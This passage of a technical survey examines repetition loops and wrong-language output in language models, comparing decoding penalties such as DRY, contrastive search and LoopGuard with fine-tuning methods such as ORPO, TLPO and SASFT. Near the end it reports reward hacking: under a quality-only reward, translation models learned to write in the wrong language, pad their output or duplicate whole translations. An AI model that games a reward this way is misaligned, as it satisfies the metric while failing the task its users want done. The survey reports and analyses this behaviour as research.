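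Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked when the decoder can only choose the token that continues the loop. Under top-p sampling with a threshold above 0.5, this happens exactly when that token's probability reaches the threshold. Under greedy decoding, it happens as soon as that token ranks first. A loop of several tokens becomes inescapable when all its positions are locked.

Temperature matters less than one might expect, and its effect depends on the software. The Transformers library applies temperature before top-p by default, so a temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability needed to lock a position from 0.90 to about 0.82. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, applies top-p first by default, so a higher temperature can't unlock a position that top-p has already reduced to one token.

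The researchers tested how often real loops lock by repeating 150 sentences and short fragments in each of the eleven models from their self-reinforcement test. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the fragments, depending on the model, were still locked during the last ten copies, compared with none under pure sampling.

A loop can also run to the length limit without locking. Qwen3-4B produced such loops in 53 of 360 structured outputs at a temperature of 0.6 with no top-p cut-off, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. Pure sampling lowered the number to 24. It prevents such loops in Llama 3.1 8B, but it also cut the share of requested list items the model produced from 66% to 47%.

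### Penalties on repeated tokens

The common remedy is to lower the logit of any token that has already appeared. Most software offers three versions, where u is the logit before the penalty:

| Penalty | New logit | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty r | u / r if u is positive, u × r if it is negative | Breaks code and data formats |
| Presence penalty a | u − a | Discourages all reuse, including expected reuse |
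| Frequency penalty f | u − f × n, where n counts earlier uses | Hits punctuation and other frequent tokens hardest |

A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from a repeated token's logit however long the loop has run, so it only raises the threshold for locking. Under top-p 0.9 with no penalty, a position locks when the loop token's probability q reaches 0.9, because no other token can then be sampled. At that probability the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), are 2.20. A penalty of a lowers the log-odds by at most a, so the position is certain to lock once the unpenalised log-odds reach 2.20 + a. This corresponds to a probability of 0.961 for a penalty of 1, 0.985 for 2 and 0.9945 for 3. After 200 copies, the typical loop token was above all three thresholds in every model that Chen and Wang measured. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the fragments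 locked.

A frequency penalty grows with every copy, so it eventually breaks a locked loop, but only if the software counts copies over the whole output. By default, llama.cpp counts only over the last 64 tokens, which stops the count from growing. In the same ten models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with that window left 56% to 99% of the fragments locked.

With a longer window, a frequency penalty can build up on tokens that the output needs to repeat, such as commas. After a hundred commas, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the next comma's logit by 10. With a 4,096-token window, this penalty cut the number of Llama 3.1 8B outputs that looped until they reached the length limit from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items produced fell from 66% to 43%, and the share of outputs that were valid JSON fell from 13% to 4%.

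Both penalties also need a large vocabulary. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model that writes single bytes, choosing from 256 tokens instead of about 150,000. All common bytes appear within the first few steps, so the penalties lowered all their scores together and had no effect on the model's loops.

The repetition penalty has another flaw, which it shares with the soft language penalty in the previous section. Its effect depends on where a model's logits sit relative to zero, even though adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. At r = 1.3, for example, the penalty lowers a logit of 13 by 3, but it would lower it by only 0.7 if all the logits were 10 lower.

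In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) ran five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. At a repetition penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens chosen by greedy decoding differed between the two runs. Much of this difference arose because the texts stayed different after the first changed token, but that change typically came within ten tokens in four of the five models. A setting that works well for one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

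The same work shows why code and data formats break. Suppose a closing bracket has a logit of 20 and has appeared before, while the next-best token is new. At r = 1.3, the bracket's logit falls by 4.6, so greedy decoding drops it even if it was up to 100 times as likely as the next-best token. At r = 1.1, the logit falls by 1.8, which lowers that factor to about six. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real-world schemas, and 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% at r = 1.1 and 23% at r = 1.3.

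Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits restored the 97%. But the penalty then suppresses repetition less at the same setting, and on four of seven models no setting up to 10 matched the ordinary penalty at 1.15 or above.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage in Gemma 4 E4B. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 answers to one request for Rust code ran to the length limit as their syntax deteriorated. After using the real command "writeln!", the model invented "writable!". It also garbled refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unaffected, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 showed no damage in the Rust tests even at 1.30.

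Mild penalties can be useful. In Chen and Wang's tests, the number of Qwen3-4B outputs that looped until they hit the output limit fell from 59 to 22 with a repetition penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens. The penalty also raised the share of requested items from 34% to 53% and the share of valid JSON from 27% to 51%.

### N-gram blocking and contrastive search

N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. If every word were one token, blocking with n = 3 would prevent a second "bis Freitag gesperrt", but it would also prevent a news article from repeating a ministry's three-word name. *Don't Repeat Yourself* found that blocking with n = 4 lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 92.1% to 81.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79.2% to 71.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

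Contrastive search looks at the model's internal states instead of the tokens. It takes the k most likely tokens and, in the form that *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) gives, picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × p − α × s

Here p is the token's probability, s is the highest cosine similarity between its internal state and that of any earlier token, and α sets the strength. (Despite the name, this is a different method from the contrastive decoding that reduced oscillating translations in the previous section.)

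Contrastive search doesn't always stop a loop. In *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a German translation stuck on the word "mittel" and measured a similarity of 0.94 between neighbouring copies and 0.33 between two different tokens. With these similarities, if the loop token has a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.05, then at α = 0.4 the loop token scores 0.16 and the rival −0.10, so the loop continues. At α = 0.6 the scores are −0.20 and −0.18, so the method narrowly picks the rival. Since a similarity can't exceed 1, the deduction can't exceed α however many copies there are, so contrastive search is in effect another bounded penalty.

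Contrastive search works well when it is active from the start, presumably because it acts before the loop grows strong. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it by having the base model Llama 2 7B continue news, encyclopedia and book texts. The results were scored with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Greedy decoding, whose output was full of repetition, scored 13 to 40, while contrastive search scored 88 to 97. Contrastive search is slower, though, because the model has to compute an internal state for every candidate token.

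### DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that the text already contains:

u′ = u − λ × b^(m − a), if m is at least a

Here m is the length of the match, the number of tokens just before this position that also came before an earlier occurrence of the same token. The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. If the text so far is "bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag" and each word and comma is one token, "gesperrt" would extend a match of two tokens and lose 0.8 points. The comma after it would lose 1.4 and the next "bis" 2.45. Once the match reaches ten tokens, the penalty is about 70, which rules the token out.

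Tables and dialogue have to repeat the same line breaks and labels, so DRY treats line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as sequence breakers. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breaker itself. *Don't Repeat Yourself* tested breakers on prompts for tables and dialogue. At 28.4% of steps, DRY without breakers penalised a token that the format required, compared with 1.2% when breakers were used.

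The paper also compared DRY with other methods on three small models, measuring the share of steps at which the output extended a repeat of at least four tokens. The share was 12.4% with no method applied, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a repetition penalty, 6.5% with DRY and 4.3% with n-gram blocking. With a placebo that penalised random tokens as often as DRY applied its penalty, it was 12.1%. Human raters preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons with a repetition penalty of 1.15, and the repetition penalty's formatting in 8%.

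Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who invented DRY, co-wrote the paper. The measure also counts harmless repeats, and the outputs stopped at 256 tokens, too few to show whether a loop would have run on for thousands.

### DRY's blind spot

Chen and Wang found that the breakers also limit the penalty. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, no match can be longer than g − 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3). A JSON list that repeats the line "name": "Volans" has a breaker, either a quotation mark or a colon, every few tokens, so DRY hardly penalizes it.

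To test this, the researchers inserted a colon at regular intervals into repeated text and counted how many fragments that were locked under top-p 0.9 stayed locked when they added DRY:

| Tokens between colons | Largest possible penalty | Fragments still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |
| 12 | 123 | 0 of 412 |

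DRY stopped the loop in all 2,843 fragments when they used semicolons, which are not breakers. The pattern held when six models generated text freely, where all 199 loops that continued despite DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

Their remedy is a second penalty based on the number of copies rather than the length of a match. For each candidate token, c is the number of earlier places in the last 4,096 tokens where the latest 24 tokens were followed by that candidate. The count ignores breakers. From c = 2 on, the penalty is 0.8 × 3^(c − 2), which gives 0.8, 2.4, 7.2, 21.6 and 64.8 for two to six copies. A penalty above 37.6 would have broken every loop they measured, so six copies are enough. The sampler applies either this penalty alone or the larger of it and DRY's own penalty.

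They compared the options on 1,800 structured outputs, 360 from each of five models:

| Setting | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended sampling only | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term only | 92 | 1 |

With both penalties, the remaining loops typically ended after six repetitions in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama 3.1 8B. Generation was about 5% slower than with DRY alone.

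### What these penalties cost

DRY makes models worse at mathematics. Its penalty starts at the third token of a repeat, and a derivation reuses expressions all the time. Qwen3-4B, for example, correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its final answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set, with changes in percentage points:

| Model and test | Recommended sampling | Change with DRY | Change with the count term only |
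|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Adding the count term to DRY did not change DRY's losses much, so they come from its original penalty.

This seems to contradict *Don't Repeat Yourself*, which reported that Llama 3 70B scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. The larger model and the easier test probably explain most of the difference. That study also limited DRY to the previous 1,024 tokens, but when Chen and Wang used the same range, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its normal result on MATH-500.

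DRY does even more harm when the prompt asks for repetition. On twelve tasks such as copying a sentence eight times or writing the same chorus after each verse, both models succeeded more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it. Ten other tasks required the same note of more than 25 tokens in every record, and every output scored zero under DRY. The models put extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the match but corrupted the text. On a stricter set of copying tasks, the count term alone recovered about half of the loss caused by DRY.

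Used alone, the count term produced 4.2 to 6.5 points fewer of the requested list items than DRY did on four of the five models. It would also have penalised at least one token in 5% of Qwen3-4B's loop-free prose outputs and 30% of Llama's. Chen and Wang recommend the combination for long lists and the count term alone for reasoning and copying, which fits their results. Most of their evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of its outputs on one set of prompts, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3-4B, so larger models have less to gain from any of these penalties.

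### Removing the loop from the stored context

When a model loops, the stored data that its attention heads read for earlier tokens fills up with copies. *LoopGuard* prunes this data and does not change the logits.

LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12% of its original size, or the top token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row. If at least two signs appear and the repetition persists, LoopGuard deletes the repeated tail from the store. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text from before the loop. The model then continues generating, and if the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps even less of the recent text.

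The developers tested this on two very small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. The method reduced the share of outputs that looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. The timing of the pruning mattered, because pruning the store continually still left 80% of the outputs looping. On a question-answering test, the F1 score was 53.6 with the method and 50.5 with the full store.

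These results give little evidence about the quality of the repaired outputs. An output counted as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, and the measures for the loop test cover variety and length, not correctness. In translation, a long source text would lie mostly outside the 32 protected tokens, so LoopGuard could delete parts that the model hasn't translated yet.

A simpler option is to stop generation when a detector finds a loop. *One Byte, One Token* does this for its byte-level model, because banning repeated byte sequences would have interfered at 41% of the steps in normal text.

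### What penalties do to translation

A translation has to repeat what the source repeats, and it has less freedom to say things differently. Shi and colleagues compared decoding rules on four translation directions with Llama 2 7B, using the best settings for each. The table gives BLEU scores:

| Direction | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
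| English to German | 22.6 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Chinese to English | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 13.4 |
| English to Chinese | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 11.6 |

Adding randomness to escape loops would therefore substantially lower the scores of a base model like this one, since top-p sampling scored 3.5 to 6.5 points below greedy decoding. Contrastive search scored almost the same as greedy decoding. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) likewise found contrastive search better than top-p sampling for German to English and slightly worse than beam search in a few cases.

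The most direct test of penalties comes from Dai and colleagues at Alibaba, who translated product titles. Such titles repeat words and often cause loops. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences in the output that repeat an earlier one:

| Model | Remedy | BLEU | COMET | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-1.3B | None | 0.7 | 0.280 | 93.3% |
| | Repetition penalty | 6.5 | 0.571 | 3.7% |
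| | Contrastive search | 5.0 | 0.482 | 0.2% |
| Qwen-7B | None | 4.1 | 0.599 | 5.7% |
| | Repetition penalty | 3.3 | 0.593 | 1.0% |
| | Contrastive search | 4.1 | 0.599 | 2.8% |

Both remedies helped NLLB a great deal because it was looping almost constantly. Qwen looped much less, and the repetition penalty lowered its BLEU score by about a fifth. This pattern makes sense, because a penalty affects every output and so improves results overall only if loops are common. But the scores are too low to show what a penalty would do to a good translation system.

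Dai and colleagues show how a penalty on every repeated word can damage a text, using the product title "Best Selling New Arrival Outdoor Shapewear Dress Women's Dresses Built-in Shapewear Maxi Dress". The penalty pushes the model to replace the later mentions of "shapewear" and "dress" with other words, which changes the meaning. They add that in a large language model, one forced replacement can cause further errors in the words that follow.

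Penalties also differ in whether they apply to the prompt. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that the repetition penalty in the common software vLLM covers tokens in the prompt, while presence and frequency penalties cover only the output. Correcting grammar means copying most of the source, and in all 27 of their main comparisons the best repetition penalty was below 1, which rewards reuse. Translation copies less, but names, numbers and web addresses often stay the same. A repetition penalty above 1 makes these less likely before the model has written them, along with any required terms from a glossary in the prompt. It might also discourage the model from copying the source sentence untranslated, though none of these studies measured that.

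Developers outside translation have settled on moderate repetition penalties. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) tested a model that describes tables in several languages. Its scores rose as the penalty increased to 1.4, but the developers chose 1.2, which stopped most of the bad loops, because they considered the penalty crude. *LZ Penalty* (2025) also gives 1.2 as the standard value. Hollows's JSON results suggest that even 1.2 could be risky for text with a lot of markup.

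DRY should be safer for single recurring words, since it ignores matches shorter than two tokens, but it may distort long names. If a ministry's German name has ten tokens, DRY lowers the last token's score by about 40 points at the second mention, so the model would probably have to alter the name. The count term would normally not affect the name, because it acts on a token only when the 24 tokens before it also match earlier text. It is therefore more promising for translation, although a contract that repeats a long clause word for word would still trigger it from the third copy.

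Translators can also avoid loops by keeping outputs short. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that splits documents at line breaks into chunks of about 500 words, because translating whole documents risked truncation and repetition. A later step, in which a model edits the translation for fluency, caused the opposite error by removing repeated terms that the glossary required, and the quality metric CometKiwi gave such edits higher scores. The developers therefore accept an edit only if it raises the CometKiwi score without lowering the share of correct terms in the document.

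## What does fine-tuning fix, and what can it make worse?

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so the user needs no special prompt or decoding rule. A few thousand good translations can remove most wrong-language output from a base model. They reduce loops much less, and training that also uses bad outputs works better on the rare errors that remain. Reinforcement learning can reduce both errors, but it can also cause them. When researchers rewarded one translation model with a quality score that ignored the output language, its wrong-language rate rose from 8% to 92%.

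### Learning from good translations

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The researchers used 7,933 human translations from the 2022 round of the WMT competition as training data, in the same four directions as the 2023 test data. LoRA training took less than half a day on one GPU.

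The table gives the number of zero-shot translations in the wrong language, which follows from the published rates, and BLEU for all outputs:

| Direction | Texts | Wrong language: before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | BLEU: before → LoRA → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 557 | 252 | 12 | 94 | 12.6 → 27.1 → 19.6 |
| English to Chinese | 2,074 | 678 | 152 | 229 | 16.3 → 29.8 → 26.6 |
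| Chinese to English | 1,976 | 96 | 20 | 64 | 17.1 → 18.3 → 17.7 |
| German to English | 549 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 35.3 → 35.6 → 36.1 |

For English to German, LoRA removed 95% of the errors and full fine-tuning 63%. This doesn't show that LoRA is better in general, because its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 200 times as high as the one for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model may have changed too little. LoRA's German BLEU was 27.1, slightly above the 25.4 that the model reached without fine-tuning when given five examples in the prompt.

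Results for loops are harder to read. The paper gives relative changes, which range from −78% to +23%. Here are the counts behind them, from separate models that the team trained and tested with one-shot prompts:

| Direction | Outputs | Loops before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3,342 | 47 | 12 | 35 |
| English to Chinese | 12,444 | 182 | 163 | 223 |
| Chinese to English | 11,856 | about 42 | 44 | 32 |
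| German to English | 2,745 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The 78% drop was from five loops to one. The 23% rise, from 182 to 223, involves more cases, but each text appears six times with different worked examples, so a few difficult texts could account for much of it. Over all four directions, there were about 276 loops before training, 220 after LoRA and 296 after full fine-tuning. Only LoRA's drop from 47 to 12 for English to German looks clearly real, and BLEU fell by 2% there. For German to English, LoRA removed four loops while BLEU fell from 36.5 to 33.1, so it did more harm than good there.

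Fine-tuning probably corrects wrong-language output better than loops because every training example shows German text after the label "German:", which is where the base model goes wrong. Clean translations contain no loops, so the model gets no training in leaving one.

### Training against bad answers

Ordinary fine-tuning has no separate penalty for a wrong language. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make models repeat themselves less, can add one. It adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one with 1% adds 0.01. When the goal is to reduce repetition, the unwanted tokens are those already in the text.

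Zan, Ding and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to translation in *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*. They first fine-tuned a model on translations in the usual way. They then changed the language named in some instructions but kept the translation, so that a request for French, for example, came with a German answer. The unlikelihood term trained the model to give that answer a low probability. This is meant to make the model use the instruction, which it can ignore if the source language alone predicts the output language.

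Preference optimisation instead uses pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues used a version called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) on about 10,000 Korean prompts. Each had a Korean answer as the good example and an English answer as the bad one. ORPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log P(good) − β × log [ odds(good) / (odds(good) + odds(bad)) ]

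P is an answer's average probability per token, its odds are P / (1 − P), and β, here 0.1, is the penalty's weight. Suppose the good answer has P = 0.6 and the bad one P = 0.3. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the penalty before weighting is 0.25. If training lowers the bad answer's P to 0.1, the unweighted penalty falls to 0.07, although the good answer is no more likely than before.

After this training, OLMo2 answered almost entirely in Korean, even at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, its average share of Korean sentences rose from 30% to 99%. SmolLM2's share rose from 84% to nearly 100%.

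Most of ORPO's gain probably came from the good answers, since ordinary fine-tuning on the Korean answers worked nearly as well. ORPO's extra effect was mainly on the probabilities the models assign to text. It widened the gap in loss between clean and language-mixed text more than any other method did, by 4.68 for OLMo2 and 0.84 for SmolLM2. DPO, which trains on the same kind of pairs but has no ordinary fine-tuning term, did much worse than both ORPO and ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers didn't investigate why.

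The researchers also checked for side effects with a Korean multiple-choice test and found no significant loss. The test was light because it left out mathematics and other long reasoning, which they considered too hard for such small models.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues at Apple shows what each half of a loss like ORPO's contributes. They started with the retry system from the section on decoding, which repairs bad translations by sampling 40 new ones. They ran it on 27 million English sentences, found about 16,800 bad translations by ALMA-7B-R, and kept 16,612 of them together with a successful repair. The repair served as the good answer and the original translation as the bad one. They then fine-tuned the model with a loss that has an ordinary term for the good answer and a preference term that widens the gap between the good and bad answers.

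The table shows how many of roughly 470,000 translations per language the detector flagged when the team used both terms or only one:

| Target language | Before | Ordinary term only | Preference term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |

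Fine-tuning on the repaired translations alone made three of the five languages slightly worse. The preference term alone worked well in four languages, but nearly 18% of the Russian translations failed. A preference term only rewards making the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The model can do this by making the bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely, and nothing then stops it from drifting towards a third kind of output. This could also be why DPO trailed ORPO in the Korean experiment.

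On the final test set, the full method cut the number of translations flagged as serious mistranslations of any kind by 96%, from 2,994 to 120. Most of the original failures were repetitive, and a separate check for repeated word sequences confirmed the improvement, so the method clearly reduces loops. Its effect on wrong-language output is unclear, because the paper's main results don't count those failures separately and the detector may miss them.

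Training on these pairs alone lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in the general quality pairs that ALMA's developers had used raised it to 81.6 without increasing failures. Flagged translations also fell by 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which the team had left out of training, although French lost 0.7 COMET points.

The gain depends somewhat on what counts as a failure. With a looser threshold that flagged eight times as many of the original translations, the reduction was 75%. A larger training set that included borderline cases made the result worse, so the training pairs need to show real failures. Finding them requires many translations, because ALMA produced only about one failure per 1,600 sentences.

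### Correcting a single token

Preference optimisation treats an answer as a unit. If a 300-word Korean answer contains one Ukrainian word, the loss pushes down the 299 good words along with the bad one. Choo and colleagues, at Samsung SDS, designed TLPO (token-level policy optimisation) to avoid this by training only at the confusion point. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt. If the answer contains no wrong-language text, training skips it.
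2. Otherwise, the method goes back to the confusion point and lists the 16 most likely tokens there.
3. It lets the model continue each candidate for three tokens, because some characters take several tokens, and checks the script of the result.
4. Candidates that lead to the wrong script get a lower reward than the others, and training shifts probability from the former to the latter.

The size of each shift depends on a number called the advantage:

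Aᵢ = pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

Here pᵢ is the candidate's probability and Rᵢ its reward. The average reward, weighted by probability, is μ, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Here is an invented case with three candidates, a reward of 1 for Korean and 0 for anything else:

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian word | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.500 |
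| Common Korean word | 0.30 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.375 |
| Rarer Korean word | 0.10 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.125 |

The common Korean word was three times as likely as the rarer one, and it gets three times the push. GRPO's formula (see the section on causes) would push both equally, making the rarer word more prominent than it was. The loss also penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities.

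The team trained the four small models from their earlier measurements to answer in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese, and compared TLPO with other methods. "Clean" is the share of responses without any wrong-language word, and accuracy is the average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

| Method | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, English counted as an error | Accuracy |
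|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English is allowed, ordinary fine-tuning cleans up the answers as well as TLPO, but it lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 0.3 for TLPO. The loss is mostly in mathematics, where the score on English school problems fell from 78.5% to 59.4%, while one set of reasoning tasks improved by 6.5 points. The Korean multiple-choice test that Lee and colleagues relied on would not have detected this kind of loss.

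Ordinary fine-tuning seems to fail in the stricter setting, where the share of clean responses falls from 63% to 47%. The training answers probably contained English words, which the models learned to use. The paper instead attributes the drop to strict language rules making such training unstable. But the fine-tuned models' accuracy is identical to two decimals on every test in both settings, so these are apparently the same models scored twice.

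Even with TLPO, banning English lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and more than a fifth of responses still contained an English word. For most users, the setting that allows English makes more sense.

Choo and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on Llama 3.1 8B in Korean. Every variant produced clean answers more than 99% of the time, so the choice of formula made no visible difference to wrong-language output. Accuracy was highest with the probability-weighted advantage and the most likely tokens as candidates. Training at the right position seems to fix the error, while the formula seems to affect how much accuracy the model loses.

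Training on 16 candidate tokens also affects the rest of the vocabulary. The total probability of wrong-language tokens outside the 16 fell, and the total probability of acceptable tokens rose. The researchers suspect that tokens of the same language share components inside the model, so suppressing a few also makes the others less likely.

TLPO requires a program to locate the error at one position, and the script check can't do this when the two languages share a script. The benchmarks also don't include translation.

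### Penalising a language inside the model

SASFT, the method that Deng and colleagues developed, applies the penalty to the model's internal activity and needs no bad examples. It builds on the finding that a language's sparse autoencoder feature rises before the model switches to that language. As *Qwen-Scope* describes it, training adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, f − α)

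The penalty used to prevent stray Chinese compares f, the strength of a Chinese feature at some position in non-Chinese text, with α, the feature's average strength in that text's language. It applies only when f is greater than α. If α is −2 for Thai, an f of −3 adds no penalty and an f of −1 adds a penalty of 1. A threshold of zero would miss the second case, because α can be negative. If a language has several features, their penalties are added together.

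The table gives the share of answers with any text in the unwanted language, for models that the team trained on its larger data set:

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plus GRPO | Plus a different penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| | Russian | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| | Korean | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
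| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| | Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| | Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

SASFT has the lowest rate of wrong-language output in every row, but the margin varies a lot. It removed all stray Korean from the smaller model's answers. In the larger model, it cut stray Chinese only from about ten answers in a thousand to seven, hardly better than the alternatives. Some of the percentage reductions printed for GRPO with Qwen3-8B don't match the rates beside them, so that comparison is uncertain.

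The scores for other abilities are mixed, although *Qwen-Scope* describes the effect as neutral or slightly positive. They come from models trained on the paper's smaller Chinese data set. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a general-knowledge test and 2.9 on a test of plausible sentence endings, and gained 2.4 in programming. Qwen3-1.7B lost 2.1 points in multilingual mathematics. Translation barely changed, with the 8B model's BLEU score going from 29.99 to 29.97. None of these tests measures whether the models can still quote a Chinese phrase in an English answer when asked, the ability that such a penalty seems most likely to harm.

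### Rewards that ignore the language

Developers of translation models often use quality estimation as the reward in reinforcement learning because it needs no human translation. However, quality estimation can rate text in the wrong language very highly (see the section on translation scores). This matters far more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

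Liu and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight translations. Suppose seven translations into Swahili each score −5 on MetricX (negated so that higher is better), and the eighth copies the English source and scores −0.5. The copy then has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. These advantages would be the same if the copy had scored −4.9, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the gap. A slight preference for copies in the reward is therefore enough to give them a large advantage.

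LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, one of the models they trained, wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time at the start. If these errors were spread evenly, 47% of the groups would contain at least one, so training would have no shortage of bad examples to reinforce. The next table shows what happened with different rewards. BLEU is the average over 1,414 translation directions:

| Reward | Wrong language | Average output length in tokens | BLEU |
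|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and a language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 |

With MetricX as its only reward, the model learned to write in the wrong language almost every time. The language check fixed this, but BLEU still ended up below its starting point because the model had learned to pad its translations with extra content. Human translations of the same texts averaged 62 tokens. Under the same MetricX-only reward, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, instead learned to write every translation twice, as in the gymnastics example from the section on translation scores.

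WALAR, the researchers' final reward, closes these gaps with two rules:

reward = −25 if the output is in the wrong language
reward = MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

The first rule gives the worst possible MetricX score. F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. It equals 2a / (m + n), where m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts and a is the number of word pairs that a multilingual language model matches by meaning. If a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation with nine matches, F1 is 0.9 and adds 18 points. Adding ten invented words to the end of the translation would lower F1 to 0.6, which adds only 12 points.

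Under the word rule, copying a few source words into the translation raises F1, because an untranslated word matches itself perfectly. The language identifier GlotLID often missed such mixtures, so the researchers used MaskLID to find the foreign text and hide it before scoring.

WALAR raised the average share of outputs in the right language for all three models the team trained. For LLaMAX translating into Swahili, the share rose from 83% to nearly 100%. However, the team used GlotLID for both the reward and the measurement, so text that it misidentified as the target language would count as a success in both.

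Other evidence suggests that the translations did get better. In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese translations in 42% of cases and rated the two translations equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. Gemini 3 Flash also scored translations against human references, and LLaMAX's average rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 after training.

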